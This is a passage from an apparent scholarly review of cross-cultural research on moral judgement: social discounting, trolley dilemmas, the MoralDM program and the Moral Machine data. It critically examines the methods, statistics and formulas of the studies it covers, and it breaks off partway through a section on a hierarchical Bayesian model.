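By 2019 more than fifty studies had found social discounting, and some researchers described it as reliable across cultures. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, found that 40 of the 43 groups tested with comparable methods consisted of Americans, university students or both. The team then ran the task with 200 households in four Bangladeshi villages, with 44 people in rural West Sumatra, Indonesia, and with 40 American undergraduates.

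Many of the villagers had little schooling, so the researchers replaced the imaginary list of a hundred people with twenty real ones, whom each participant put in order using cards. For five of these people, participants chose repeatedly between a ticket with a prize for themselves and a ticket with a prize for that person. They chose behind a screen, and a lottery determined which choice would count. The largest prizes were worth half a day's to a full day's wages, given as rice in Bangladesh and as money elsewhere.

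The American students behaved as in earlier studies. According to the fitted model, their sharing with an unrelated person needier than themselves fell from 0.71 at rank 1 to about 0.41 at rank 20. In Indonesia it fell from 0.67 to about 0.64, and in Bangladesh it stayed at 0.15. Neither village sample showed a reliable effect of distance. Need mattered in all three places. Less needy people received 0.19 less than needier people in the United States, 0.13 less in Bangladesh and 0.31 less in Indonesia.

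In the raw Indonesian data, generosity fell slightly with social distance, but the effect disappeared once Tiokhin and colleagues accounted for how needy each recipient was. This resembles Nagel and Waldmann's finding about physical distance.

The Bangladeshi result is weaker evidence than the size of the sample suggests, because 160 of the 200 participants gave nothing to anybody, so their giving could not fall with social distance. Tiokhin and colleagues also found no decline among the participants who did give, but there were only 40 of them. The Indonesians shared about as much as the Americans, so they could have given less to more distant people, but they did not. Although the Indonesian sample had only 44 people, the study could probably have detected a decline less than half as steep as the American one.

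The lists may also have covered different ranges of closeness. Participants could not name anyone from their own household, which probably excluded a villager's husband and children but not the mother of a student who had moved away. Closeness ratings fell less steeply along the Indonesian list than along the American one (0.86 against 1.23). That difference alone would have made sharing in Indonesia fall about 70 per cent as steeply as in the United States, but it fell only about a tenth as steeply.

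Local norms are a more likely explanation. Bangladeshi villagers told the researchers that giving to someone who is not in need looks like a claim to superiority. Indonesians expect each other to share windfalls, especially with the needy. When participants explained their choices, most people at every site mentioned need. A majority mentioned relationships only in the United States, compared with 45 per cent in Indonesia and 15 per cent in Bangladesh. A model of these villagers would require a large weight on need and a weight near zero on social distance, at least outside the household.

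*Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* compares participants from the United States, China and Kenya. The Kenyan participants shared much less than the others, however close the recipient was, while the American and Chinese participants did not differ reliably.

### China compared with Germany and France

Differences between student samples are smaller and less consistent. In *Charity Begins at Home*, Strombach, Jin and colleagues (2013) had 50 students in Bonn and 55 at Zhejiang University choose either €75 each for themselves and another person or a larger sum, up to €165, for themselves alone. The median k was 0.069 for the Germans and 0.077 for the Chinese, but neither k nor V differed reliably between the two groups.

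The Germans were more generous to the closest person, and the Chinese were more generous to people at positions 20, 50 and 100. Strombach and colleagues conclude that culture affects generosity even though k is the same. But they made seven comparisons, and only the difference at position 100 would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The sharing option also paid out more money in total whenever the selfish sum was below €150. The Chinese choices were closer to those that paid out the most overall, so Chinese students may have been generous to strangers because they cared about the total, whoever received it.

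Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, let 51 students in Guangzhou and 51 in Lyon divide a sum of money however they liked. They tested whether the effect of distance differed by country and found that it did. The Chinese students gave 84 per cent to the closest person and the French students gave 67 per cent, but both groups gave 43 per cent at position 10. Generosity therefore fell faster with distance among the Chinese students, and the difference came from how they treated their families. The two groups did not differ reliably at any distance in their generosity towards people who were not relatives.

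The Chinese students were less generous than the Germans to the closest person, and more generous than the French. The tasks may explain some of this, since participants in Lyon and Guangzhou lost one unit of money for each unit they gave away, whereas in Bonn and Zhejiang sharing often increased the total. France and Germany may also differ from each other. Neither result supports a general rule that collectivism makes people discount less. In *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting*, Ishii and Eisen (2018) even found that Japanese participants discounted more steeply than North Americans.

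*What Makes You Generous?* (Ma, Pei and Jin, 2015) found that within China, people who grew up in the countryside discounted less than those from cities, mainly because they were more generous to strangers and distant acquaintances. A value of k estimated from students in Guangzhou may therefore not hold even for nearby villages.

### Pushing with a pole in 45 countries

Trolley experiments give some evidence about physical nearness. People object more to killing one person to save five when the killer uses personal force, meaning the force of his or her own muscles, on the victim. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested this in 45 countries in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. They compared a case in which a switch drops a man from a footbridge onto the track with one in which somebody pushes him off with a pole. Participants rated the act from 1 (completely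 unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), then judged a similar case about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea.

The main analyses left out 81 per cent of the 27,502 people who finished the survey, most often because they already knew dilemmas of this kind. The researchers sorted countries into Eastern, Southern and Western groups, following an earlier classification based on moral preferences. Force lowered the trolley ratings by 0.85 points in the Eastern group, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. It lowered the speedboat ratings by 1.18, 0.72 and 0.51 points respectively.

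Bago and colleagues call the effect culturally universal, meaning that it appeared in every group they tested. They analysed each group separately and did not test whether the size of the effect differed between groups. The effect was smallest in the Western group in both dilemmas, but when they added the people who already knew such dilemmas, the three speedboat effects became almost equal (0.74, 0.69 and 0.71). The evidence for a difference in size is therefore weak. A shared pattern that varies in strength would fit the trolley dilemma results in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020).

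Personal force is an imperfect measure of nearness, because a person has to be near someone to push him but can stand just as near and use a switch. Bago and colleagues also compared pushing the man by hand with pushing him with a pole and found no evidence that touching him made a difference. People seem to object to the pushing rather than the closeness, which is consistent with physical distance having little or no weight of its own. A stronger test would move the decision-maker further away while keeping the force the same.

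*Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) found that Russians and people in English-speaking countries both judged harm through physical contact worse than harm without it. This need not conflict with the result about the pole, because someone who kills by contact usually uses force as well.

Bago and colleagues also tested whether force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. They used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and required a value above 10 to claim an effect. The factor was about 150 billion in the Western group, 9.4 in the Southern group, just short of the threshold, and 0.6 in the Eastern group, too close to 1 to favour either hypothesis. The Eastern result does not show that participants there do not combine force and intention in this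 way, because the researchers had wanted 1,800 people in each group for this test and had only 323 in the Eastern one after exclusions. Their prediction that collectivism would strengthen the combined effect also remains undecided, with Bayes factors of 1.2 for the trolley dilemma and 0.9 for the speedboat dilemma.

### Whether the scales mean the same thing

The speedboat dilemmas were originally written for Americans, and 19 per cent of participants in the Eastern group said they found the material confusing, compared with 12 per cent in the Southern group and 9 per cent in the Western. Bago and colleagues removed these people from the main analyses, but others may have misunderstood a story without realising it.

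Participants who understand a story may still use the rating scale differently. Arutyunova and colleagues note that some groups, such as Asians, prefer the middle of a scale, while others, such as Americans, more often choose the ends. They cite earlier work to argue that this habit does not distort comparisons of averages. That may hold when judgements are spread around the middle, but McKee and colleagues' ratings were mostly near the top. If people in one country moved every rating a fifth of the way towards 50, a judgement of 84 would become 77, and a slope of −3.7 per step of distance would become −3.0. A researcher comparing this country with another would find lower severity and a weaker effect of distance, even if the underlying judgements were identical.

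This habit probably does not account for all the differences between the six countries. It would explain the whole gap between Brazil and China on physical harm only if Chinese participants had moved their ratings almost two fifths of the way to the middle. Americans, who supposedly like the ends of scales, also rated emotional harm about as low as the Chinese did. Still, a researcher who adds the missing interaction to McKee and colleagues' model should compare ratios of slopes as well as the slopes themselves, because moving every rating towards the middle shrinks all of a country's slopes by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged.

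Measures of closeness also have problems. McKee and colleagues used the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, a set of pictures in which two circles overlap to different degrees. Bangladeshi villagers had trouble understanding it, so Tiokhin and colleagues had them place photographs of people at different distances from themselves instead. The same relationship can also feel closer in one country than in another. On a scale from 0 (closest) to 100 (most distant), the Chinese students in Liu and colleagues' study on average put their fathers at 7 and their neighbours at 47, while the French students put them at 20 and 71.

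Ranked lists add a further difficulty, because the step from rank 1 to rank 2 may be much larger than the step from 90 to 91, and someone who loves two sisters equally still has to put one of them second. Suppose that felt distance is c times the rank and that a benefit to someone at felt distance d is worth V / (1 + κd). Then

v(N) = V / (1 + κcN)

and the k that researchers estimate is really κ times c. A person with many close relatives has a small c and a shallow curve, even if her concern fades with felt distance just as fast as anyone else's. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data can tell apart two different settings of a model's parameters. Here the choices reveal only the product, so researchers need a separate measure of c.

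Strombach and colleagues tried to avoid ranking by showing participants a line of a hundred figures and asking them to think of a person for each of seven positions. Liu and colleagues used a similar line, and 27 of their 51 French students put a relative at position 20, compared with 11 of the 51 Chinese students. The same position therefore often meant a different kind of relationship in the two countries. The comparison would be clearer if researchers asked about a mother, a neighbour and a stranger in every country, and recorded how close and how needy each one is.

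Stretching or squeezing a scale can make a steep curve look shallower, so it could explain part of the difference between Chinese and European students. But it cannot easily make a steep curve look flat, so it is less likely to explain why the Indonesian villagers shared almost as much with people further down their lists, even though they felt less close to them.

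## MoralDM and its lists of sacred values

MoralDM is a program designed to reproduce some people's refusal to make certain trades at all. Models of generosity such as social discounting, by contrast, assume that people will trade one person's good against another's at some rate. MoralDM takes a dilemma written in simple English, looks up which values a given culture holds sacred and returns one choice. Computer scientists at Northwestern University presented it in three conference papers in 2008. The main paper, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008), appeared at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

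Their running example comes from a 1999 study by the psychologists Ritov and Baron. A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there but cause 100 people in the first camp to die. Dehghani (2009) reports in his doctoral dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, that 63 per cent of the participants would not redirect the convoy.

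Psychologists explain such answers by sacred values, which Baron and Spranca traced in 1997 to rules about acts rather than outcomes. Someone who holds life sacred may find causing 100 deaths about as wrong as causing 1,000, and so prefer to do nothing. MoralDM models this by keeping utilities finite and comparing them more coarsely when a sacred value is at stake. Baron and Spranca objected to giving a sacred value infinite utility because people would then spend everything they had on protecting it, which nobody does.

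### From an English story to a choice

First, an experimenter rewrites the dilemma in short, plain sentences. A language program translates these into formal logic, and if a sentence is ambiguous, the experimenter picks the right reading. In the convoy dilemma, the resulting statements record that "you" can give an order, that the order would save one group and kill another, and that the alternative is to do nothing. Dehghani and colleagues use this step to guard against what they call tailorability, the risk that researchers will encode a story in whatever way makes their model succeed.

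MoralDM then checks each choice for sacred values. It works out what the choice would cause and whom or what this would affect, and looks for that combination on a stored list. For the convoy, the relevant entry is "SacredValue Person Dying". The program also draws on more than a million general facts about everyday objects and events.

The third step adds up the good and bad consequences of each choice and compares the totals by order of magnitude. A parameter k, between 0 and 1, sets how coarse the comparison is. Two utilities a and b are close if

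|a − b| ≤ k × max(|a|, |b|)

and distant if the difference is larger than that. With k at 0.1, for example, 100 and 95 are close but 100 and 50 are distant. With k at 0.6, both pairs are close. A higher k therefore makes the program less sensitive to quantities, and a sacred value raises k.

Finally, two modules work on the case in parallel. One applies rules:

- If no sacred value is involved, it picks the choice with the highest utility.
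- If a sacred value is involved and the utilities are close, it picks the choice that does not violate the value.
- If a sacred value is involved but the utilities are distant, it picks the choice with the highest utility after all.

The other module compares the new case with every case the program has already solved. It looks for similar relations rather than objects, so the convoy can match a story about road safety, in which moving funds to another area would save 200 lives there and lose 50 in the first. A solved case is used only if it is similar enough and its utilities have the same relation, close or distant, as those in the new case. Each such case is treated as a vote for the choice that corresponds to its solution. When the modules disagree, the 2008 version follows the rules, while in the dissertation a very similar solved case can overrule them.

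### The convoy arithmetic

Redirecting the convoy saves 1,000 people and kills 100, for a utility of 900. By the same count, doing nothing has a utility of −900. MoralDM sets the starting value of k by the formula

k = 1 − |a| / |b|

which gives 1 − 900/900 = 0. It then adds a modifier ε if a sacred value is involved, or subtracts it if none is. The modifier is k / (1 − k) when k is below one half, and (1 − k) / k otherwise. With k at 0, ε is 0 / 1 = 0, but Dehghani and colleagues use a value of 1. The printed formula gives 1 only when k is exactly one half.

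The error matters because the sacred value has no effect if ε is 0. The utilities stay distant, so the third rule applies and the program redirects the convoy, the opposite of what most people chose.

Setting ε to 1 does not solve the problem either. It raises k to 1, which makes the limit 900, but the utilities, 900 and −900, differ by 1,800. The paper nonetheless reports that they are close at this setting. Since k cannot exceed 1, no permitted value would make them close.

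Both problems recur in the other versions. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008), a paper for a qualitative reasoning (QR) workshop, contains the same formulas and numbers, as does the dissertation. The third 2008 paper, *MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues), written for a cognitive science conference (CogSci), omits the formula for k and refers readers to the QR paper. Its worked example is the road-safety case, with utilities of 150 and −150. It also calls these almost equal, although they differ by 300 and the limit cannot exceed 150.

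The program gave the right answer for the convoy, so its code presumably did something other than what the papers print. It may have compared the deaths under each choice, 1,000 and 100. Then k starts at 0.9 and ε is about 0.11. The limit is about 1,011 with a sacred value and about 789 without one, so the difference of 900 counts as close in the first case and distant in the second. Both results agree with the paper, although k slightly exceeds its maximum of 1 with a sacred value.

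Even with this repair, the numbers don't affect the result. When k is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, the gap between them always equals k times the larger. Any increase in k therefore makes them close and any decrease makes them distant, whether the order saves 1,000 people or a million. The parameter k is supposed to measure how sensitive someone is to quantities, but under this formula it works as a switch set by the sacred value. The program would then behave like someone who refuses to trade lives, however many the trade would save, unless another adjustment lowered k again.

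### The path to the patient

The other adjustments depend on how the harm comes about. Waldmann and Dieterich found in 2007 that people are more willing to sacrifice one person for several when they act on the threat, which the papers call the agent of harm, than when they act on the patient. The CogSci paper describes one of their scenarios, in which a bomb in a restaurant threatens nine guests. Somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, or throw one guest onto the bomb. People were more likely to choose throwing the bomb.

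The four versions of MoralDM differ on this finding and on how the program uses it. They also adjust k depending on whether the act harms the patient directly or indirectly.

| Version | People follow the numbers more when acting on | MoralDM follows the numbers more when the act is on | MoralDM follows the numbers more when the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghani and colleagues, AAAI | the threat | the patient | indirect |
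| Dehghani and colleagues, QR | the patient | the patient | direct |
| Dehghani and colleagues, CogSci | the patient | the patient | direct |
| Dehghani, dissertation | the patient | the threat | direct |

The AAAI paper's summary of the finding fits the bomb scenario, but its rule reverses the finding. In the QR and CogSci papers, the rule matches the summary, and both contradict the scenario. The dissertation's summary also contradicts the scenario, though its rule fits. On directness, the QR paper, the CogSci paper and the dissertation all report that people become less sensitive to numbers when they cause harm directly. Only the AAAI paper has a rule that agrees with this, so no version gets both rules right. These inconsistencies don't affect the convoy, because Dehghani and colleagues treat its two choices as having the same causal structure, but anyone rebuilding the program from the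 papers would have to decide which rules to use.

These rules are the closest MoralDM comes to modelling psychological distance. They describe the causal path from the act to the patient, but not the relation between the patient and the decision-maker. If the decision-maker's sister were in the first camp, the program would count her as one of the 100. A modeller could add "own sister, dying" to the list of sacred values, but this would only divide patients into those who may be traded and those who may not. It could not represent concern that fades gradually from sisters to cousins to neighbours, as in social discounting.

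### How well the program matched people

In the first test in the AAAI paper, MoralDM was given eight scenarios from Ritov and Baron's study and from Waldmann and Dieterich's. It chose the same option as most participants in all eight. The rules alone also gave the majority answer in all eight. Analogy did so in five, because it had no solved case to draw on at the start and found no good match for two later scenarios.

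The second test used all twelve of Ritov and Baron's scenarios, including four from the first test. The language program could not translate eight of the twelve, so the researchers encoded those by hand, without the safeguard that automatic translation provides against tailoring the inputs to the model. MoralDM matched the majority's choice in eleven scenarios, eight through rules alone and three through analogy.

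These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always picked the option with the lower total utility would have done at least as well. Dehghani and colleagues say that most participants chose that option in every scenario of the first test, and the dissertation says that cost-benefit analysis gets the answers wrong in both sets. The tests contain no scenario without a sacred value and none in which the numbers are so lopsided that people set the value aside, so they cannot show whether MoralDM switches between its rules at the right moments. According to the dissertation, Dehghani also set the threshold for "similar enough" by trying out values on four of the test scenarios.

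The program also does not predict how many people will choose each option. For the convoy it returns "do nothing", and it would return the same answer whether 63 or 99 per cent of people agreed.

A third experiment tested how accumulating solved cases affects the program's answers. The researchers built 254 libraries from the eight scenarios of the first test, covering every combination of one to seven cases, and had the analogy module solve the scenarios left out of each. With larger libraries, the module answered correctly more often and failed to answer less often (correlations of .97 and −.95 with library size, each based on seven sizes). The share of wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant.

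### A missing fact about Israeli land

In the second test, MoralDM's rules failed on a scenario about Israeli settlements. The program had complete information about the case, but it lacked the cultural knowledge to establish that Israelis regard Israeli land as sacred.

Analogy succeeded on three of the four scenarios on which the rules failed, for instance by comparing one to a case about saving a nature preserve. This helps when the list of sacred values has gaps, but a modeller cannot learn from such a comparison whether a particular people treats a particular piece of land as sacred.

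Someone has to write MoralDM's list of sacred values for each culture. To model the Menominee, a Native American people, Dehghani proposes adding an entry that makes nature sacred, and leaving it out for European Americans in the same region. The method is transparent, since anyone can read the list and dispute an entry, but it treats everyone in a culture as holding the same values equally strongly. The papers cite a study by Lim and Baron in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, in which cultures differed both in what they protected and in how sensitive they were to quantities. MoralDM can represent the first difference in its lists. To represent the second, k, the program's parameter for sensitivity to quantity, would have to vary between cultures, but the program calculates k from the case. Psychological Value Theory, a later model, instead estimates culture as a number.

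MoralDM is also limited to trades within one kind of moral good, such as lives against lives, as Dehghani notes. Many disputes over sacred values set different goods against each other, for example land against lives, and he thinks modelling them would require a module for emotion.

### Iranian answers and a new rule

The 2008 papers left tests on several cultures to future work, and Dehghani took up that work in his dissertation. He gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 students and final-year school pupils in Iran. One was the convoy dilemma, and the others were about saving some species of fish by letting others die out, exchanging an old forest for a larger one, and moving financial support from one factory to a bigger one.

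Of the participants, 67 per cent held human life sacred, 42 per cent the fish, 29 per cent the forest and 23 per cent the factory. As MoralDM would predict, 89 per cent of those who held the forest sacred refused to act in that dilemma, as did 85 per cent of those who held the factory sacred. But 79 per cent of those who held life sacred redirected the convoy, and 81 per cent of those who held the fish sacred also acted. Many explained that it is right to sacrifice a smaller group to save a larger one.

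Dehghani concluded that the list of sacred values was not enough to represent Iranian culture, because people can hold a value sacred and still think it right to sacrifice it for the same value on a larger scale. He added a rule for cultures that regard such sacrifice as moral. The program picks a choice if it involves a sacred value and sacrifices some for the good of more. With this rule, MoralDM matched the Iranian majority in all four dilemmas.

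Dehghani wrote the new rule after seeing the Iranian answers, so the match shows that the program can be adjusted to fit them, but not that it can predict them. Only the convoy case required the rule. In the other three cases, most participants did not hold the value sacred, and he describes them as weighing costs and benefits. The new rule also selects the choice with the highest utility, so a program that only maximised utility would apparently have matched all four majorities too. The support for a separate rule comes from the reasons people gave, which MoralDM does not predict.

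### Stories that Iranians grow up with

The dissertation also tests a different way for culture to enter moral judgement. People may compare a new dilemma with stories they have known since childhood and copy what the hero did. Dehghani first asked 199 Iranians online to name important cultural and moral stories. He chose three that praise sacrifice:

- Pourya Vali, a champion wrestler, overhears his opponent's mother praying that her son will win the prize money for a house, and loses the match on purpose.
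- Hossein Fahmideh, a boy in the Iran-Iraq war, throws himself under a tank with a grenade to stop an advance.
- A farmer sees that a landslide has blocked a railway line, sets fire to his coat and stands on the track to stop the train. Iranian children read this story in their third-year schoolbook.

Participants did not see the original stories, but read a new dilemma that resembled one of them and said what the main character should do. Some versions changed only surface details, such as replacing the wrestler with a table tennis player and the house with a wedding. Others changed the structure, so that the mother wanted expensive clothes for herself. If people reason by analogy, structural changes should weaken the influence of the hero's example, but surface changes should not. The participants were 364 Iranians and 48 students at Northwestern, who did not know the stories. The table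 gives the percentage who favoured the sacrifice.

| Story and group | Surface changed | Structure changed | Both changed | Sacred value changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler, Iranians | 83 | 65 | 82 | 68 |
| Wrestler, Americans | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boy soldier, Iranians | 50 | 32 | 45 | 30 |
| Boy soldier, Americans | 33 | 17 | 25 | 22 |
| Farmer, Iranians | 83 | 56 | 47 | not tested |
| Farmer, Americans | 46 | 37 | 48 | not tested |

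In all three stories, Iranians favoured the sacrifice less often when only the structure changed than when only the surface changed. Support should also have fallen when both changed, but it hardly did in the wrestler's and soldier's stories. Dehghani suggests that these versions reminded people of other Iranian stories about sacrifice. The results follow the prediction for the farmer's story, which has one standard version and few rivals.

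He attributes the pattern to the stories because the American percentages did not differ significantly between versions. That comparison is weak because there were only 48 Americans, and about a dozen read each version of the first two stories. In the soldier's case, the Americans' support fell by 16 points when the structure changed, almost as much as the Iranians' 18. Support may have fallen because, in the changed version, the boy's commander would call in a strike if warned in time, which leaves less reason for the boy to die. Changing the structure can therefore alter the merits of a sacrifice as well as its resemblance to a story.

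Participants' own accounts suggest that they reasoned by analogy. Among Iranians who listed structural similarities between the wrestling dilemma and the original story, 92 per cent chose the sacrifice. Among those who listed structural differences, 71 per cent chose winning. But participants chose before describing the similarities, so some may have been justifying a decision they had reached in another way.

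The last column comes close to testing social distance. In the surface version of the soldier's story, a boy in the war between Bosnians and Serbs faces enemy buses. In the version with a changed sacred value, he is a Serb and the buses are Bosnian. Iranian support for his sacrifice fell from 50 per cent in the first version to 30 per cent in the second. Dehghani attributes the drop to the sacred value of defending Muslim land. Iranians may also have felt closer to the Bosnians as fellow Muslims, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Social distance can therefore be an unstated part of a list of sacred values.

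To simulate the results, Dehghani added the three original stories to MoralDM's library. When a new version differs only on the surface, the analogy module finds the matching story, checks that the main character's intention would have the same moral value in the new setting, and recommends the sacrifice. When the structure differs, the intention fails this check and the rules pick whatever benefits the main character most. The program reproduces the direction of the effect, but it predicts that the wrestler will play to win in every version with a structural or sacred-value change. Between 65 and 82 per cent of Iranians wanted him to lose in those versions, so these predictions are errors by the standard of the earlier tests, which required the program to match the majority's choice.

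Research from 2021 found that Iranians and Americans judge everyday dilemmas mostly alike, so the large gaps between them in these experiments should not be taken as typical. The results are compatible because Dehghani chose stories that were famous in Iran and wrote dilemmas to resemble them. A model may need few or no cultural entries for ordinary cases.

### Finding the right precedent

Representing a culture through stories or past decisions requires a large library, and MoralDM compares each new case with everything in it. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, point out that this becomes unmanageable with as many cases as a person remembers and is not a believable account of human memory. They extended the program with MAC/FAC, a model of how people are reminded of things, in which a quick search picks out a few promising memories for detailed comparison. Instead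 of storing each case separately, they also explored using generalisations, which keep what several solved cases have in common. They tested the extended program under three conditions on easily confused moral scenarios.

Generalisation could also reduce how much cultural knowledge researchers write by hand. Dehghani had proposed gathering decisions from one culture and letting a program extract the rules they share, because writing rules by hand is slow and error-prone. The quality of those rules would depend on which decisions went into the library. If all of them concerned strangers, as in the convoy case, the program could not learn how people in that culture treat their relatives.

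## The Moral Machine data and the Bayesian model built on it

The Moral Machine website has collected far more moral decisions than any library that MoralDM drew on, and from most of the world. As in the convoy dilemma, everyone in its crash scenarios is a stranger. A modeller can therefore use the data to study culture, with reservations about who answered and how, but not how people treat those close to them.

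### Thirteen crashes at a time

In each Moral Machine scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail. The car kills one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors to the website see a picture of each outcome and answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the one they prefer. Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that include a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017.

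Each session has thirteen crashes, two for each of six contrasts between the groups of characters: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and number. The remaining crash is entirely random. In every crash, the program also randomly picks which group will die if the car does nothing, whether one group is riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors allow about 26 million dilemmas, so a visitor will almost never see the same one twice.

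Because the program mixes the factors at random, the researchers can estimate the effect of each one by subtraction. For age, they take the probability that people spare young characters and subtract the probability that they spare old ones, averaging over everything else in the scenarios. The difference is 0.49, which means that when a young group faced an old one, people spared the young about 75 per cent of the time and the old about 25 per cent. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. People had weaker preferences for women, fit characters and those of high status, and only a slight preference for letting the car stay on course.

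These averages do not show how individuals answer. An effect of 0.1 for sex would appear if everyone spared women 55 per cent of the time, or if one person in ten always spared women and the other nine ignored sex.

### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 that had at least 100 respondents and described each by its nine effects. They standardised each effect, so that a country's score shows how far it lies from the average country in units of the usual spread between countries. A clustering program then joined the most similar countries into groups, and the groups into larger groups, until three clusters remained:

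- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and mainly Muslim ones such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French rule.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for women and for fit characters. All three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers, to about the same extent.

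Standardising gives all nine effects equal influence on the clusters, including those that hardly vary between countries. It also means a "weak" preference is weak only compared with other countries, so people in the Southern cluster may still spare a human over a cat most of the time.

Awad and colleagues found that several national statistics correlated with the answers, but do not claim to have found the causes. People in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives, and people in collectivistic countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. In countries with more economic inequality, people favoured high-status characters more. People from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because they see more rule-breaking that goes unpunished. Countries that are culturally closer to the United States, according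 to the World Values Survey, also gave answers more similar to those from the United States, with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries.

### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

From June 2017, the website also had a "Classic" mode with three trolley cases and no cars. The Switch and Footbridge cases are the standard versions. In the Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five people, so the trolley would still reach them if the body of the one person on the loop did not stop it. That person's death seems to be a means of saving the five, as in the Footbridge case, but nobody has to push anyone.

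Awad and colleagues analysed answers from 70,000 people in the 42 countries where at least 200 people had responded to all three cases. Averaged across countries, support for the sacrifice was 81 per cent in the Switch case, 72 per cent in the Loop case and 51 per cent in the Footbridge case. The order was the same in every country. The Footbridge figure is high for a case that most people are supposed to reject, perhaps partly because of the sample. Of the roughly 20,000 people who filled in a survey, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college.

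Willingness to sacrifice varied a good deal, including within Asia. China and Japan were among the least willing Asian countries, while the United States was among the most willing Western ones, so earlier studies that compared only these countries probably exaggerated the difference between East and West.

Once the samples were large, the gap between Switch and Loop was similar across countries, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied. Suppose countries differed only in action bias. In the equation P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)), subtracting 1 from U in all three cases would lower the average percentages from 81, 72 and 51 to 61, 49 and 28, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge would still be 21 points. A model therefore probably needs a weight on pushing somebody that differs between countries. Bago and colleagues found only weak evidence of such differences in their study of personal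 force, but they compared three groups of countries rather than individual ones.

Awad and colleagues linked each country's willingness to sacrifice with its relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. An earlier study of 39 countries found higher relational mobility in Western Europe and the Americas, according to IESE Insight. Across the 23 countries with relational mobility data, it was correlated with willingness to sacrifice in all three cases (.67 for Switch, .56 for Loop and .64 for Footbridge). The correlations held after the researchers controlled for individualism, religiosity and national income. Among Asian countries alone, they were between .83 and .95, but there were only six such countries in the comparison.

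The proposed explanation is about reputation. In experiments, people put less trust in someone who endorses the sacrifice. Expressing or even holding that view would therefore be socially risky in a society where friends are hard to replace. This explanation depends on the decision-maker's relationships with people who might hear of the decision, not on social distance to the people on the tracks, who remain strangers.

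Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2020), in *Revised analysis shows relational mobility predicts sacrificial behavior in Footbridge*, reanalysed the same data and found no link with relational mobility in the Switch and Loop cases. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to Claessens et al*, accept that this may be right. The experiments that found a loss of trust all used the Footbridge case or something like it, at least as part of a set, and two North American studies that used only the Switch case found no such loss. If the reanalysis is correct, the national differences in the Switch and Loop cases remain unexplained. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link. A modeller could use relational mobility to guess how people in an untested country would answer the Footbridge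 case, but it is not the established cause of their answers.

### From characters to features

Kim and colleagues built their model to predict what a particular visitor will choose in the crash scenarios with self-driving cars, which national averages do not do. The model starts with a list of 24 counts for each outcome, covering the characters and circumstances such as crossing on a red light. If it gave each of the twenty characters its own weight, it would learn nothing about male doctors from an answer about a female doctor.

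Kim and colleagues therefore translate the characters into 18 more abstract features, such as "female", "old", "doctor" and "non-human". They write the translation as a table of zeros and ones, A, with a one wherever a character has a feature. If Θ is the list of counts for an outcome, AΘ is the list of features, and the utility of the outcome is

u(Θ) = wᵀAΘ

This is the weighted sum from the trolley example, with w as the list of weights. U is the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying on course, and the same choice equation converts it into the probability that the visitor has the car swerve.

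In one crash on the website, two old men and an old woman are crossing on red, and a man, a woman and a boy are in the car. The car will kill the three pedestrians unless it swerves and kills the passengers. Suppose a visitor has only four weights: 1 for each person saved, −0.6 if that person is old, 0.4 if young and −0.3 if crossing on red. Swerving saves the pedestrians and has a utility of 3 − 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.3. Staying on course saves the passengers and has a utility of 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. U is 0.3 − 3.4 = −3.1, so the probability that this visitor makes the car swerve is about 4 per cent.

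### How the group fills in for missing answers

Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model treats each person's weights as draws from a bell-shaped distribution centered on the group's averages. A simplified case with a single weight shows how this affects the estimate for someone who gave few answers.

Let w be the weight on sparing a young person rather than an old one, and suppose that each crash sets one young person against one old person who are otherwise alike. Then U = w, and the model's probability of sparing the young person is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). In the visitor's group, w has an average of m and a standard deviation of s. The visitor has judged n of these crashes and spared the old person every time. The most probable value of w is the one that satisfies

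w = m − n s² p

The estimate moves further from the group's average if the group is diverse, because a large s makes an unusual person more probable. The table gives results for some invented groups.

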